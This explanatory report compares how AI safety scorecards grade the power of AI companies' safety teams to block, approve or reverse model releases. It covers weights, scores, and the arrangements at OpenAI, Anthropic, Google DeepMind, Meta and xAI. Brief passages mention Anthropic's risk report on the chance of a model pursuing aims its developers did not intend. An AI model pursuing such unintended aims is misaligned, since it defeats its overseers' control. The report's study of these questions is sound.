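# How ratings of AI companies grade the authority of safety teams

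## What is safety team authority, and who rates it?

Safety team authority is the formal power of an AI company's safety staff to block, delay, escalate or change decisions about its models. It is different from team size. At one company, three hundred safety researchers might test every new model and report their findings to managers who are free to launch it anyway. At another, ten researchers might have to agree before any model is released. The smaller team has more authority, even though the larger one costs far more and probably knows more.

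Several outside bodies publish scorecards that grade AI companies on a common set of safety indicators. Many indicators concern what a company does or achieves, such as which tests it runs or how its models behave. A few, including the authority of safety teams, are structural, meaning that they concern how the company is organised.

### Four forms of authority

The structural indicators touch on four kinds of power.

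- A deployment veto is the power to stop a model's release that no one in management can override. A head of safety would hold one if a chief executive who wanted to launch on Monday had no way round the refusal.
- A reporting line connects the head of safety to the person or body that the head answers to. At Meta, according to the grading sheets in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Director of Alignment and Risk works under the Chief AI Officer, who also approves releases.
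- A board safety committee is a committee of directors charged with overseeing safety decisions. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has one, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).
- A protected budget is money, staff or computing power reserved for safety that product managers cannot redirect. An example would be a tenth of the company's chips, which stay with the safety researchers even in a month when a product team runs short.

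The examples for the veto and the budget are invented, because clear real ones are scarce. The Future of Life Institute could not determine which body inside Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, can halt a deployment independently of the executives. The closest example of a budget in its grading sheets is Meta's promise that the Chief AI Officer will ensure the Director of Alignment and Risk has sufficient people, money and computing power. That promise appears to let the Chief AI Officer, who also approves launches, decide how much is sufficient.

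A board committee is also a slightly odd item on the list, because directors are not safety staff. It adds to the safety team's authority only if the team's warnings reach it.

### Advising, approving, vetoing and reversing

Much of the confusion about who can stop a release comes from running together four different acts.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is a body of staff who review a model's test results and recommend whether the safeguards suffice for release. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that leadership can even decide without the group's participation. The group's formal power is limited to making recommendations, however expert it is and however rarely it is overruled.

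Approval is permission that a process requires. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who carries out the company's safety policy and approves relevant decisions about developing and deploying models. But the chief executive makes the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate. An approval can therefore be one of two that are required, in which case the approver's authority depends on what happens when the two people disagree.

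An approval becomes a veto when the release cannot go ahead without it and nobody else can give it. Anthropic has a narrow version of this. If the company wants to proceed largely because its own model adds little to the risk that competitors already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) must both explicitly approve the risk report. The LTBT is a body of trustees who have no financial stake and can appoint directors. Either body could stop the plan by withholding its consent. In ordinary cases, the chief executive and the RSO tell both bodies what they have decided, and the Future of Life Institute found it unclear whether either body could then say no. Here too, directors and trustees hold the power rather than the safety team.

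OpenAI's SSC may reverse a decision after the leadership has made it, or order a different course. This is a real power, but to use it the committee has to learn of the decision, meet, and act against something that management has already settled and may already have sold to customers. If the company has published the model's weights for anyone to download, the release can't be recalled. Where a release needs a committee's prior consent, the committee can stop it by doing nothing.

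Stelling and colleagues studied twelve companies and found it generally unclear who makes the final decision or holds a right of veto.

### Three lines of defence

Other industries typically divide these jobs using the standard "three lines of defence" model, which separates the people who take risks, the people who advise and challenge them, and the people who audit both groups. In an AI company, the managers who decide to train and ship models take the risks. A risk officer and supporting staff would challenge them, and auditors would check whether both groups are doing what the company has promised.

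*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which borrows from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, argues that managers work under deadlines and performance targets, so a company needs a senior manager who does not. The main duty of this executive risk officer is to oversee risk, not to build or sell products. The officer should answer for the process of managing risk but should not personally make the risky decisions, because an adviser who also decides has a conflict of interest. Internal auditors report to a committee of the board for a similar reason. Campos and colleagues warn that risk processes can become "purely performative" without regular independent checks. The board oversees senior management as a whole.

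This model is hard to reconcile with a deployment veto. A head of safety who can stop a release takes part in the decision, and so joins the line they are supposed to challenge. Stelling and colleagues could not tell which line Anthropic's RSO belonged to, because the officer both approves deployments, which is work for the people who take risks, and oversees the policy, which is work for the people who question them. The Future of Life Institute departs from the model by recommending that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the SAG, which would give an advisory group the power to decide.

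A power to refuse seems much narrower than a power to decide, because the holder of a veto cannot launch anything. The auditors and the board still need to watch the veto-holder, who may approve a model too easily as well as block it.

### Where companies write it down

Companies that make these powers public usually do so in a safety framework, a policy on how they assess severe risks and decide whether to proceed. The core of a framework is a set of if-then rules. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the company must hold its security at a specified level. That level is meant to keep the yearly chance of economic damage on the order of $500 million below 1%.

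The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates the first version to September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research centre GovAI, explains that the original policy defined levels of capability and the protections each required, and that Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put those protections in place in time. Anthropic also promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, according to Anthropic's own account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such documents. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

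AI companies' safety policies regularly address authority. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the independent model evaluator METR, lists accountability as a shared element, meaning that companies intend to set up internal and external oversight of how they carry out the policy. This oversight matters more when a policy's if-then rules leave room for judgment. A rule with a numerical threshold leaves little, but Stelling and colleagues found that companies typically describe the risk they will tolerate with words like "severe" or "acceptable", so the person with the final say decides what the threshold means.

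Once companies had begun to publish safety frameworks, outsiders could grade them. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed a way for governments, academics and civil society to do this, with a grade from A to F on each of seven criteria. The paper included sample grades to illustrate the scheme but did not rate actual companies.

### Three scorecards

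The AI Safety Index comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Competition may reward profit over safety, and the institute hopes that the pressure of a visible grade will counter that. The fourth edition, of July 2026, covers nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected public documents, news reports and test results up to 3 June and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Five of the nine replied, and replying is itself one of the 37 indicators. A panel of seven outside experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, then read the evidence and gave each domain a letter grade. Each panellist could decide how much any indicator should count. The index covers authority mainly under "risk governance", within the domain on safety frameworks, and under "company structure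 and mandate". The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume that they are telling the truth.

SaferAI, a research nonprofit that specialises in risk management, rates only the frameworks, and its own researchers assign the marks. For the study by Stelling and colleagues, they scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria on a scale from 0 to 100%. One researcher made the first pass over the governance criteria, and two more reviewed every score. They published a quotation and a reason for each mark, so readers can see exactly where they disagree. The drawback is that companies earn credit for written commitments whether or not they keep them. The researchers cite xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, which promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally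 reports them. A company could likewise earn marks by promising its safety staff a veto without granting one. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped write one of the frameworks it rates, that of the Emirati company G42.

AI Lab Watch is the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, who launched it without funding or affiliation (Stein-Perlman, 2024, *Introducing AI Lab Watch*) and released a rebuilt version in May 2025. Stein-Perlman reads public information, decides what companies ought to be doing, and assigns both the scores and the weights, which AI Lab Watch (2025) describes as "largely judgment calls". The site grades seven companies in seven categories, such as risk assessment and the prevention of misuse, but has no category for governance. In announcing the rebuilt version, Stein-Perlman (2025, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*) admitted to not feeling great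 about the numbers and to seeing the site mostly as a collection of information. The site was last updated in September 2025, so it is now less useful as a guide to current practice than as a contrast, an example of a careful observer grading AI companies on safety without giving authority its own category.

These three scorecards are less independent than they look. The Future of Life Institute's own panel does its grading, but the institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks and some of the underlying evidence from SaferAI, and part of its record of safety research from AI Lab Watch. When the institute and SaferAI both report that Google DeepMind's framework names no executive risk officer, their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than two. The scores can still differ. SaferAI placed Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while the other two scorecards put Google DeepMind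 clearly ahead. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to having looked only at what the frameworks commit each company to do.

### Substitute or complement

The company with ten safety staff in the earlier example might cut them to five but give those five a firmer veto and direct access to the board. Would it be as safe as before?

If authority is a substitute for headcount and funding, a company short of one can compensate with more of the other. If authority is a complement, each is worth little without the other. Five people who can veto any model still have to find dangerous behaviour before they can object to it. Without the time or computing power to run tests, they can only refuse every model or approve every model, and neither is a good safety policy. Three hundred researchers without authority can find a flaw but can't stop the company from releasing the product.

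Both views could well be partly right. A company with more testers than it needs might lose nothing by trading a few of them for a better reporting line, but no reporting line would help a company without testers.

People who design oversight bodies tend to treat power and resources as separate matters. *How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, lists whether the board's decisions should bind the company and what resources the board needs as separate design questions. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers likewise has one measure on assigning responsibility for risk and another on giving the people responsible enough staff, money and computing power. The Future of Life Institute's recommendations differ by company. It recommends that xAI build a substantial safety team, and that OpenAI, which has several, stop its leadership from overriding the advisers.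 One would expect these recommendations from a rater who thinks every company needs both staff and power, but they are weak evidence of how the seven panellists weigh one against the other.

If a rater adds up the marks on a scorecard, a high mark for authority will offset a low mark for staffing, even when a safety team's authority does not make up for a lack of staff in practice.

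## Which ratings grade authority, and how much does it count?

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both grade authority, but neither guarantees it much weight. SaferAI's criteria on decision-making, on advice and challenge, and on oversight together make up about 16% of a company's overall score. The Future of Life Institute leaves the weights to its reviewers, so authority could account for anywhere from none to a third of a company's grade. AI Lab Watch had a category for internal governance in 2024, but Stein-Perlman left it out of the 2025 version.

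### SaferAI's weights

Stelling and colleagues sort their 65 criteria into four dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the whole process. Each dimension counts for a quarter of the overall score. The governance dimension has twenty criteria in six parts.

| Part of risk governance | Weight within governance | Criteria | Share of overall score, per criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
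| Decision-making | 25% | Named owners for each risk; a management risk committee; protocols for go/no-go decisions; escalation procedures for incidents | 1.56% |
| Advice and challenge | 20% | An executive risk officer with sufficient resources; an advisory committee; a system for tracking risks; people who can challenge management; risk reports to senior management and the board; a central risk team | 0.83% |
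| Audit | 20% | Internal audit; external auditors | 2.5% |
| Oversight | 20% | A board committee; a governing body outside the board | 2.5% |
| Culture | 10% | Tone from the top; risk culture; speak-up culture | 0.83% |
| Transparency | 5% | Public reporting on risks; public reporting on governance; sharing information with other companies and governments | 0.42% |

The last column is the product of the weights. An executive risk officer is one of six equal criteria in a part worth 20% of a dimension worth 25%, so it is worth 25% × 20% × 1/6, or about 0.83% of the overall score. A go/no-go protocol, meaning a clear account of how the company decides whether to develop or release a model, is worth 25% × 25% × 25%, or 1.56%. A board committee is worth 25% × 20% × 50%, or 2.5%. The average for the 65 criteria is 1.54%, so the officer counts for about half as much as the average criterion, and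 the board committee counts for about 1.6 times as much.

SaferAI gives a board committee three times the weight of a risk officer because the committee is grouped with fewer other criteria, so the difference doesn't show that SaferAI considers it three times as important. Stelling and colleagues write that they set weights by importance, and in other dimensions they do weight criteria within the same part differently. For example, a company's own search for unknown risks counts for 70% of its part and a search by outsiders for 30%. Within governance, however, they divide each part evenly among its criteria. The officer shares 20% of the dimension with five other criteria, while the board committee shares 20% with one. If SaferAI merged its criteria on tracking risks and reporting them, the officer's share would rise to 1% of the total score, even if SaferAI considered officers no more important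 than before.

The researchers score each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company gets 0% if its framework does not mention the practice, 10% for barely acknowledging it, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 75% for substantial detail with minor gaps. The steps are smaller at the ends of the scale because the researchers wanted to distinguish frameworks that omit a practice from those that mention it in passing. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider".

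Anthropic scores 75% on the criterion for an executive risk officer because it has a Responsible Scaling Officer. That adds only about 0.6 points (0.75 × 0.83) to its overall score of 34%. Judging by the rounded scores for each dimension, Anthropic would stay slightly ahead of OpenAI without those points. The role also contributes to Anthropic's marks for risk ownership, and to its marks for culture because staff can anonymously report breaches of the policy to the officer. Abolishing the post might therefore lower Anthropic's overall score by about two points.

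A policy of halting development when safeguards fall short counts for 3.25% of the overall score (25% × 65% × 20%). That is more than any of the arrangements for deciding to halt, and about twice the weight of a go/no-go protocol. The policy belongs to the dimension on analysing risk, not to governance. One could defend its weight on the grounds that a firm rule leaves less to the judgment of whoever is in charge, although somebody still has to declare that the safeguards have fallen short.

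Criteria with small weights can still move a company up the table because the overall scores are close together. Google DeepMind scores 20% overall, with nothing for a risk officer or a board committee and half marks for its go/no-go protocol. Full marks on all three would add about four percentage points and lift it from fifth place to roughly level with G42 in third.

### SaferAI's governance scores

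The twelve companies score between 7% and 49% for governance, with a median of 20%. Anthropic scores highest (49%), followed by G42 (38%) and OpenAI (35%). Microsoft (24%), NVIDIA (23%) and Amazon (22%) are a little above the median. The six below the median are the South Korean internet company Naver (17%), xAI (16%), Meta (15%), Google DeepMind (11%), the coding start-up Magic (10%) and the Canadian developer Cohere (7%).

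These marks are low, but a company could do much better by copying what others already do. Stelling and colleagues calculated the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on each criterion. It would score 75% for governance, which is 55 points above the median and the widest gap in any dimension. For risk analysis, it would score only 28%, against a median of 17%. The researchers suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from banking, aviation and nuclear power, but that perhaps nobody yet knows how to do some of the risk analysis.

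A less flattering explanation is that a committee is easy to describe. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the best mark went to a company outside the five leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that such companies may publish more ambitious commitments because they face less pressure to carry them out. The 75% is therefore good evidence that companies are willing to write these arrangements down, but weaker evidence that a company building the most capable models could follow all of them at once.

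A governance score is also only a loose guide to authority. xAI gets 0% for oversight and 4% for advice and challenge, but 58% for culture, largely because of its commitments on whistleblowers and staff surveys. Culture makes up a tenth of the governance dimension but supplies almost a third of xAI's score. xAI's total is higher than Google DeepMind's, but much of the difference comes from measures other than authority, so it is weak evidence that xAI gives its safety staff more power.

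Small differences in the totals are not worth much attention, because the study's summary and detailed tables differ by a few points for several companies. OpenAI has 35% for governance in one and 39% in the other, and xAI has 16% and 19%.

The changes over time are more informative, because the researchers explain some of them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (July 2025) includes an earlier round of SaferAI's scores for the five leading developers, calculated with the same weights. Anthropic's and Meta's scores have barely changed since then, but Google DeepMind's has fallen from 16% to 11% and xAI's from 23% to 16%.

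Both companies had rewritten their frameworks. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils involved in these decisions, including Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The new version refers only to an "appropriate governance function". Google DeepMind's mark for advice and challenge fell from 28% to 14% in the detailed results. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in many of its commitments, including one to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency. Its mark for escalation procedures fell from 75% to 50%.

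As Stelling and colleagues point out, neither company has necessarily changed what it does internally. Google DeepMind's three councils might still meet every week. But outsiders now have less information about which body reviews a dangerous model, and a lower mark seems a fair way to record that.

These scores describe commitments from 2025. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The weights are likely to outlast the scores, because SaferAI keeps its method fixed so that readers can compare rounds.

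### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The AI Safety Index has two indicators on authority, each one of four in its domain. "Risk governance", in the safety frameworks domain, covers whether a company has clear risk owners, independent oversight, a culture that favours safety, and open disclosure of how it manages risk. "Company structure and mandate", in the governance and accountability domain, covers whether the company's legal structure includes enforceable commitments to put safety before profit. The other three indicators in that domain concern whistleblowing.

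The second domain gives the panel a reason to look beyond the safety framework. SaferAI also assessed every public document for its first ratings, in 2024, but later narrowed its assessment to frameworks, partly because companies that published a lot had an advantage. SaferAI now gives no credit for a power set out in a company's charter unless the framework also mentions it, while the Future of Life Institute's panel can still take that power into account.

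The institute's reviewers grade whole domains rather than individual indicators. They grade against absolute standards, so a mediocre company would not do well just because its rivals were worse. The institute assigned reviewers to domains according to their expertise, so not every reviewer graded every domain.

Each letter grade has a value on the American grade-point scale, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. The institute averages the reviewers' grades to get a company's score for each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

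If every reviewer weighted the indicators in a domain equally, each of the two indicators on authority would count for a quarter of a sixth of the overall score, or 4.2%, and the two together for 8.3%. Each of the ten indicators in the domain on information sharing would count for only 1.7%. A company's legal structure would therefore count two and a half times as much as whether the company answered the institute's survey.

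But the Future of Life Institute fixes no weights within a domain, so reviewers need not weigh everything in it equally. One reviewer might base almost the whole grade on who can stop a launch, while another might focus mostly on whistleblowers. At the extremes, authority could determine two domain grades completely or not affect them at all, which gives the range from zero to a third. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't work out the weights reviewers used.

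This is a real disadvantage compared with SaferAI's method, where anyone who disagrees with a weight can change it and recalculate. But a reviewer can take into account how a company's arrangements work together. A fixed formula gives an advisory committee the same credit whether or not the chief executive can ignore it, unless a separate criterion covers that. An expert reading the whole file can decide that the chief executive's power to ignore the committee makes it nearly worthless.

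The July 2026 grades are below, next to SaferAI's governance scores for the companies that both ratings cover. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek are Chinese, and Mistral is French.

| Company | AI Safety Index, overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | SaferAI, risk governance (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B | 49% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | 35% |
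| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C- | 11% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | 15% |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | not rated |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D- | not rated |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | not rated |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | not rated |

In the other four domains, the highest grades were a B+ for information sharing, a B- for current harms, a C+ for risk assessment and a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

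Authority clearly had some influence on these grades. Several reviewers complained that binding authority and independent oversight were weak across the published frameworks, and they specifically criticised OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Yet Google DeepMind, which has SaferAI's lowest governance score of the five leading developers, received the panel's third-best grade for its framework. The reviewers criticised its lack of clear decision-making authority but credited it with matching security levels to different dangers. The panel gives one grade for the whole domain, so a strength in one area can hide a weakness in another.

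Anthropic's results show that a change in grade can be hard to interpret. In the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute gave the company a C+ for its safety framework. Two months later, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the grade rose to a B-.

The panel may have thought that the framework's detail and accountability arrangements, including the Responsible Scaling Officer, outweighed the lost promise. The change may also be partly due to a new panel member, Robert Trager of Oxford University. Each domain gets only a single letter grade, which isn't enough to tell whether either explanation is right.

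In governance and accountability, Anthropic's grade rose from B- to B over the same period and Meta's from D to D+, while OpenAI's fell from C+ to C and xAI's from D to F. These changes may have nothing to do with authority. For example, reviewers marked Meta down in this domain for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, and xAI did not answer the institute's survey this time, though it had answered earlier ones.

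The Future of Life Institute produces the index twice a year. In early December 2026, it still listed the summer edition on its home page, so the July grades remain the latest.

### The category that AI Lab Watch dropped

One objection to the internal governance category in the 2024 version of AI Lab Watch was that it rewarded legal structures and overlooked the checks inside older companies. Raters will notice when a young AI laboratory sets up a trust or writes a public mission into its charter. They may miss the lawyers, compliance staff and internal auditors who can hold up a product at a company like Google or Microsoft. Such a company hired these people long before chatbots became a concern, and may not think to describe them as AI safety measures.

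The objection has some force, but a rater can answer it and still grade authority. Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft the highest mark for internal audit because its framework places AI under the company's ordinary governance procedures, including independent internal audit. Google DeepMind also scored higher when its framework still named the Google councils. Older companies can therefore get credit for existing checks if they say which ones apply to AI.

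Ordinary corporate checks may not deserve much credit. Compliance departments mostly exist to keep a company within the law, and an auditor who is excellent at finding fraud might not know whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Microsoft and Amazon both score far below Anthropic, though Stelling and colleagues seem to have expected established companies to have an advantage in governance. They suggest that AI may require different practices from ordinary corporate governance, that the companies may not have written their experience into their frameworks, or that companies with less capable models may face less pressure to publish the details.

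Stein-Perlman left the category out in 2025, which avoids having to judge between a new trust and an old audit department. The scores still vary widely without it. Stelling and colleagues report that AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% overall and Meta 5%. But a reader can't tell from those scores whether anyone at either company could stop a release.

### Other attempts

The rubric that Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung published in 2024 is now mainly of historical interest, because later raters went further in applying the idea. It uses letter grades for broad criteria and, like the Future of Life Institute's approach, leaves the grader to decide what each criterion requires in practice. Stelling and colleagues object that words like "robustness" leave open which practices would satisfy them, so they broke their own criteria down into checklists. A checklist is easier for a company trying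 to improve, because the company can see that a better mark for oversight requires naming a board committee and describing what it does.

The Future of Life Institute also mentions Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which compares how much developers disclose about their models. Disclosure helps outsiders see who holds power, but a company could fully disclose that its chief executive decides everything.

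The *OpenAI Report Card* does grade authority, though only at OpenAI. It appeared a year after the company's October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, which allowed OpenAI to restructure and left a nonprofit foundation in control of the business. Almost all of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, where they have obligations to investors. The agreement required the foundation to add one director who was not on the business's board. In September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety. Two of its eleven directors then sat only on the foundation's board.

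The *OpenAI Report Card* concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, "but not the intent". SaferAI gave OpenAI 90% for its board committee, one of the highest marks for any company on any criterion. The two assessments are compatible because SaferAI was checking whether OpenAI's framework describes a committee with power over safety decisions. A board can have all the formal powers it needs and still be reluctant to use them if most of its members also have to look after investors who would lose money as a result.

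## Who can stop a release, and how is that power graded?

None of the five leading developers has published a framework that clearly lets safety staff stop a release against management's wishes. SaferAI still gives some of their arrangements high marks, because it looks for a clear procedure and good advice rather than a veto.

### OpenAI

OpenAI describes its procedure in unusual detail in its *Preparedness Framework*, last published in April 2025. The framework applies to every frontier model the company plans to release, some agents that only staff use, and major changes such as publishing an existing model's weights. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides.

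Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that is unusually good at biology. Staff run automated tests, compare the results with levels they set in advance, and send the SAG a Capabilities Report. The SAG can decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies. The two thresholds are "High", for a model that significantly increases an existing danger, and "Critical", for one that creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

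Staff also write a Safeguards Report, which sets out how the model could cause severe harm, what protects against each possibility, and how well those protections work. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or, if it finds the protections inadequate, recommend stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

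At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone they designate makes the final decision and decides whether to accept any remaining risk. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group cannot "filibuster", so the group can't block a release by failing to reach a view.

The chief executive has influence over the SAG before it meets, because leadership appoints its members and its chair, who makes any final decision on the group's behalf. Members serve for one year, and leadership chooses whether to reappoint them. A member who objected to a launch could therefore lose their seat within about a year without being dismissed.

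The SAG does have some influence, because its judgment about thresholds determines which protections the rules require, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation. A chief executive who wanted to release a dangerous model might therefore have to reject written advice that much of the company could read about.

A chief executive who overruled the SAG could still argue that OpenAI had followed its own rules exactly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and European law, commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. But for details of who governs deployment, it refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework*, under which leadership decides what risk to accept. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a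 violation remains unclear.

#### The changes of autumn 2026

OpenAI is now rewriting these rules. It announced the rewrite in August, after concluding that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In the 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model reached that threshold.

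In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at a task. The question of who can stop a model would then arise during training, well before there is anything to release.

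In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, staff use and public release. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The review covers the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*.

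The reviews seem to meet the Future of Life Institute's July recommendation to evaluate the risks of internal use before staff start using a model widely. They do not meet its recommendation to remove the leadership's override. According to 日本時事新聞, the SAG may check the decisions at each stage, but this is not a right to refuse. The SAG does have the final say when people at OpenAI disagree about whether to publish a safety incident.

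There is also a dispute over who carries out the assessments. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI says that the team remains. This matters because the SAG works from written reports and so depends heavily on the people who write them.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive has the final say on risk assessments, so a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) who refused to approve a model would probably lose a formal dispute. The refusal might still make the disagreement known.

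The chief executive of Anthropic has a lot of room for judgment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses, among other dangers, the chance that a model will pursue aims its developers did not intend. Two of its claims are that severe and pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely, and that if such misalignment exists, catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Two sensible people could accept both claims and still disagree about whether to go ahead, and the chief executive's view would prevail.

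Anthropic has been revising its policy quickly, and lists version 3.4, from 8 July 2026, as the current one. The most relevant change came in April, when it authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. It still isn't clear that the trustees can block an ordinary release, but they can have outsiders examine the case for it. The Future of Life Institute's latest grade reflects the April change but not the July version.

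The August risk report also contains a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the misalignment assessment. Claude's role is advisory, and it has no power to stop a release.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils but no single decision-maker, so it was unclear what would happen if two councils approved a model and the third objected. Outsiders now don't know which councils take part or which would prevail in a disagreement. Google may well have settled this internally. The Future of Life Institute recommends that the company establish clear decision-making authority, appoint an executive risk officer and arrange independent audits.

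Meta's arrangement is simpler, since everyone at the company can know that a launch needs the Chief AI Officer's permission. But the Director of Alignment and Risk, who reports to that officer, can presumably stop a launch only by persuading the officer.

The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI that connects a breach of the company's danger thresholds to a decision about deployment. A model could fail a test without anyone being responsible for deciding what happens next. Giving safety staff a veto would not fix this by itself, because xAI would also have to say which results should lead them to use it.

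The table sorts the bodies by what they can do, using the companies' frameworks and the Future of Life Institute's findings.

| Company | Advises | Approves | Can veto | Can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SAG | Chief executive or designate | Nobody | Board |
| Anthropic | Outside reviewers of some risk reports | RSO, then chief executive, who has the final say | Board and LTBT, but only if the company relies on the risk that competitors already pose | Unclear |
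| Google DeepMind | Unclear; formerly three councils | Unnamed "governance function" | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta | Director of Alignment and Risk, presumably | Chief AI Officer | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| xAI | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named |

The only clear veto belongs to directors and trustees, and it applies to one unusual case. Most of the power companies have given safety staff is advisory.

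### How the raters mark these arrangements

Three of SaferAI's criteria closely concern release decisions: the go/no-go protocol, the advisory committee, and people who can challenge management. The table gives the marks that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2025. The last column combines them using SaferAI's weights, in which the protocol counts nearly twice as much as either of the other two criteria.

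| Company | Go/no-go protocol | Advisory committee | People who can challenge management | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 90% | 75% | 67% |
| Meta | 75% | 25% | 25% | 49% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 90% | 0% | 47% |
| Anthropic | 75% | 10% | 25% | 45% |
| xAI | 10% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

OpenAI scores well ahead of the other companies, although its chief executive can ignore the committee that earned it most of those marks. Meta and Anthropic share the best mark for a go/no-go protocol, although neither lets safety staff overrule management. A company can evidently score well by explaining clearly how it makes a decision, even if a senior executive makes it.

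Anthropic ranks low partly because SaferAI scores its RSO under a separate criterion, for an executive risk officer. Anthropic gets 75% on that criterion, and the other four companies get nothing. Including it brings Anthropic to 51%, almost level with OpenAI's 53%. SaferAI therefore gives about the same credit for an officer whose approval Anthropic requires as for a committee whose advice OpenAI can reject.

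Some of these marks are out of date. Google DeepMind's 90% for an advisory committee has almost certainly fallen, because the company's total score for advice and challenge halved after it removed the three councils from its framework. Meta has also updated its framework, so its 75% may not reflect the Chief AI Officer's current role.

None of SaferAI's twenty governance criteria is worded as a question about a veto. This is probably deliberate, because SaferAI bases its criteria on the three lines of defence model. Under that model, a risk committee should review the evidence, give its opinion and leave the decision to managers, as the SAG does.

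The Future of Life Institute treats the OpenAI leadership's power to override the SAG as a defect, and asks Google DeepMind to say which body can halt a deployment independently of its executives. If OpenAI removed that power, its grade from the institute's panel might rise while its SaferAI mark for having an advisory committee fell, since the SAG would no longer be merely advisory. SaferAI might offset this with a higher mark for the go/no-go protocol, but the two raters still have no common standard for a company to aim at.

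Nor can outsiders tell from the panel's C+ for OpenAI's safety framework whether the override cost the company a whole grade or nothing.

### Should the chief executive have the last word?

One argument for giving the chief executive the final say on a release is accountability. If one person makes the decision, the board and the public know whom to hold responsible when it goes wrong. Giving the safety team a veto could make responsibility less clear. After a disaster, the chief executive might point out that the safety team had let the model through, and the safety team might reply that it had only been asked about the safeguards.

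But holding someone responsible afterwards does little good if the harm is irreversible. Accountability also depends on a board that knows enough to judge the decision. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, doubts that the company's nonprofit has the staff and access it needs for proper oversight. Directors will also notice a late launch much more easily than a catastrophe that the delay prevented, which gives a chief executive reason to worry more about the delay.

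A safety team's veto need not relieve the chief executive of responsibility. The chief executive would still decide whether to launch each model the team had cleared, and the team would be responsible only for judging whether the safeguards were good enough.

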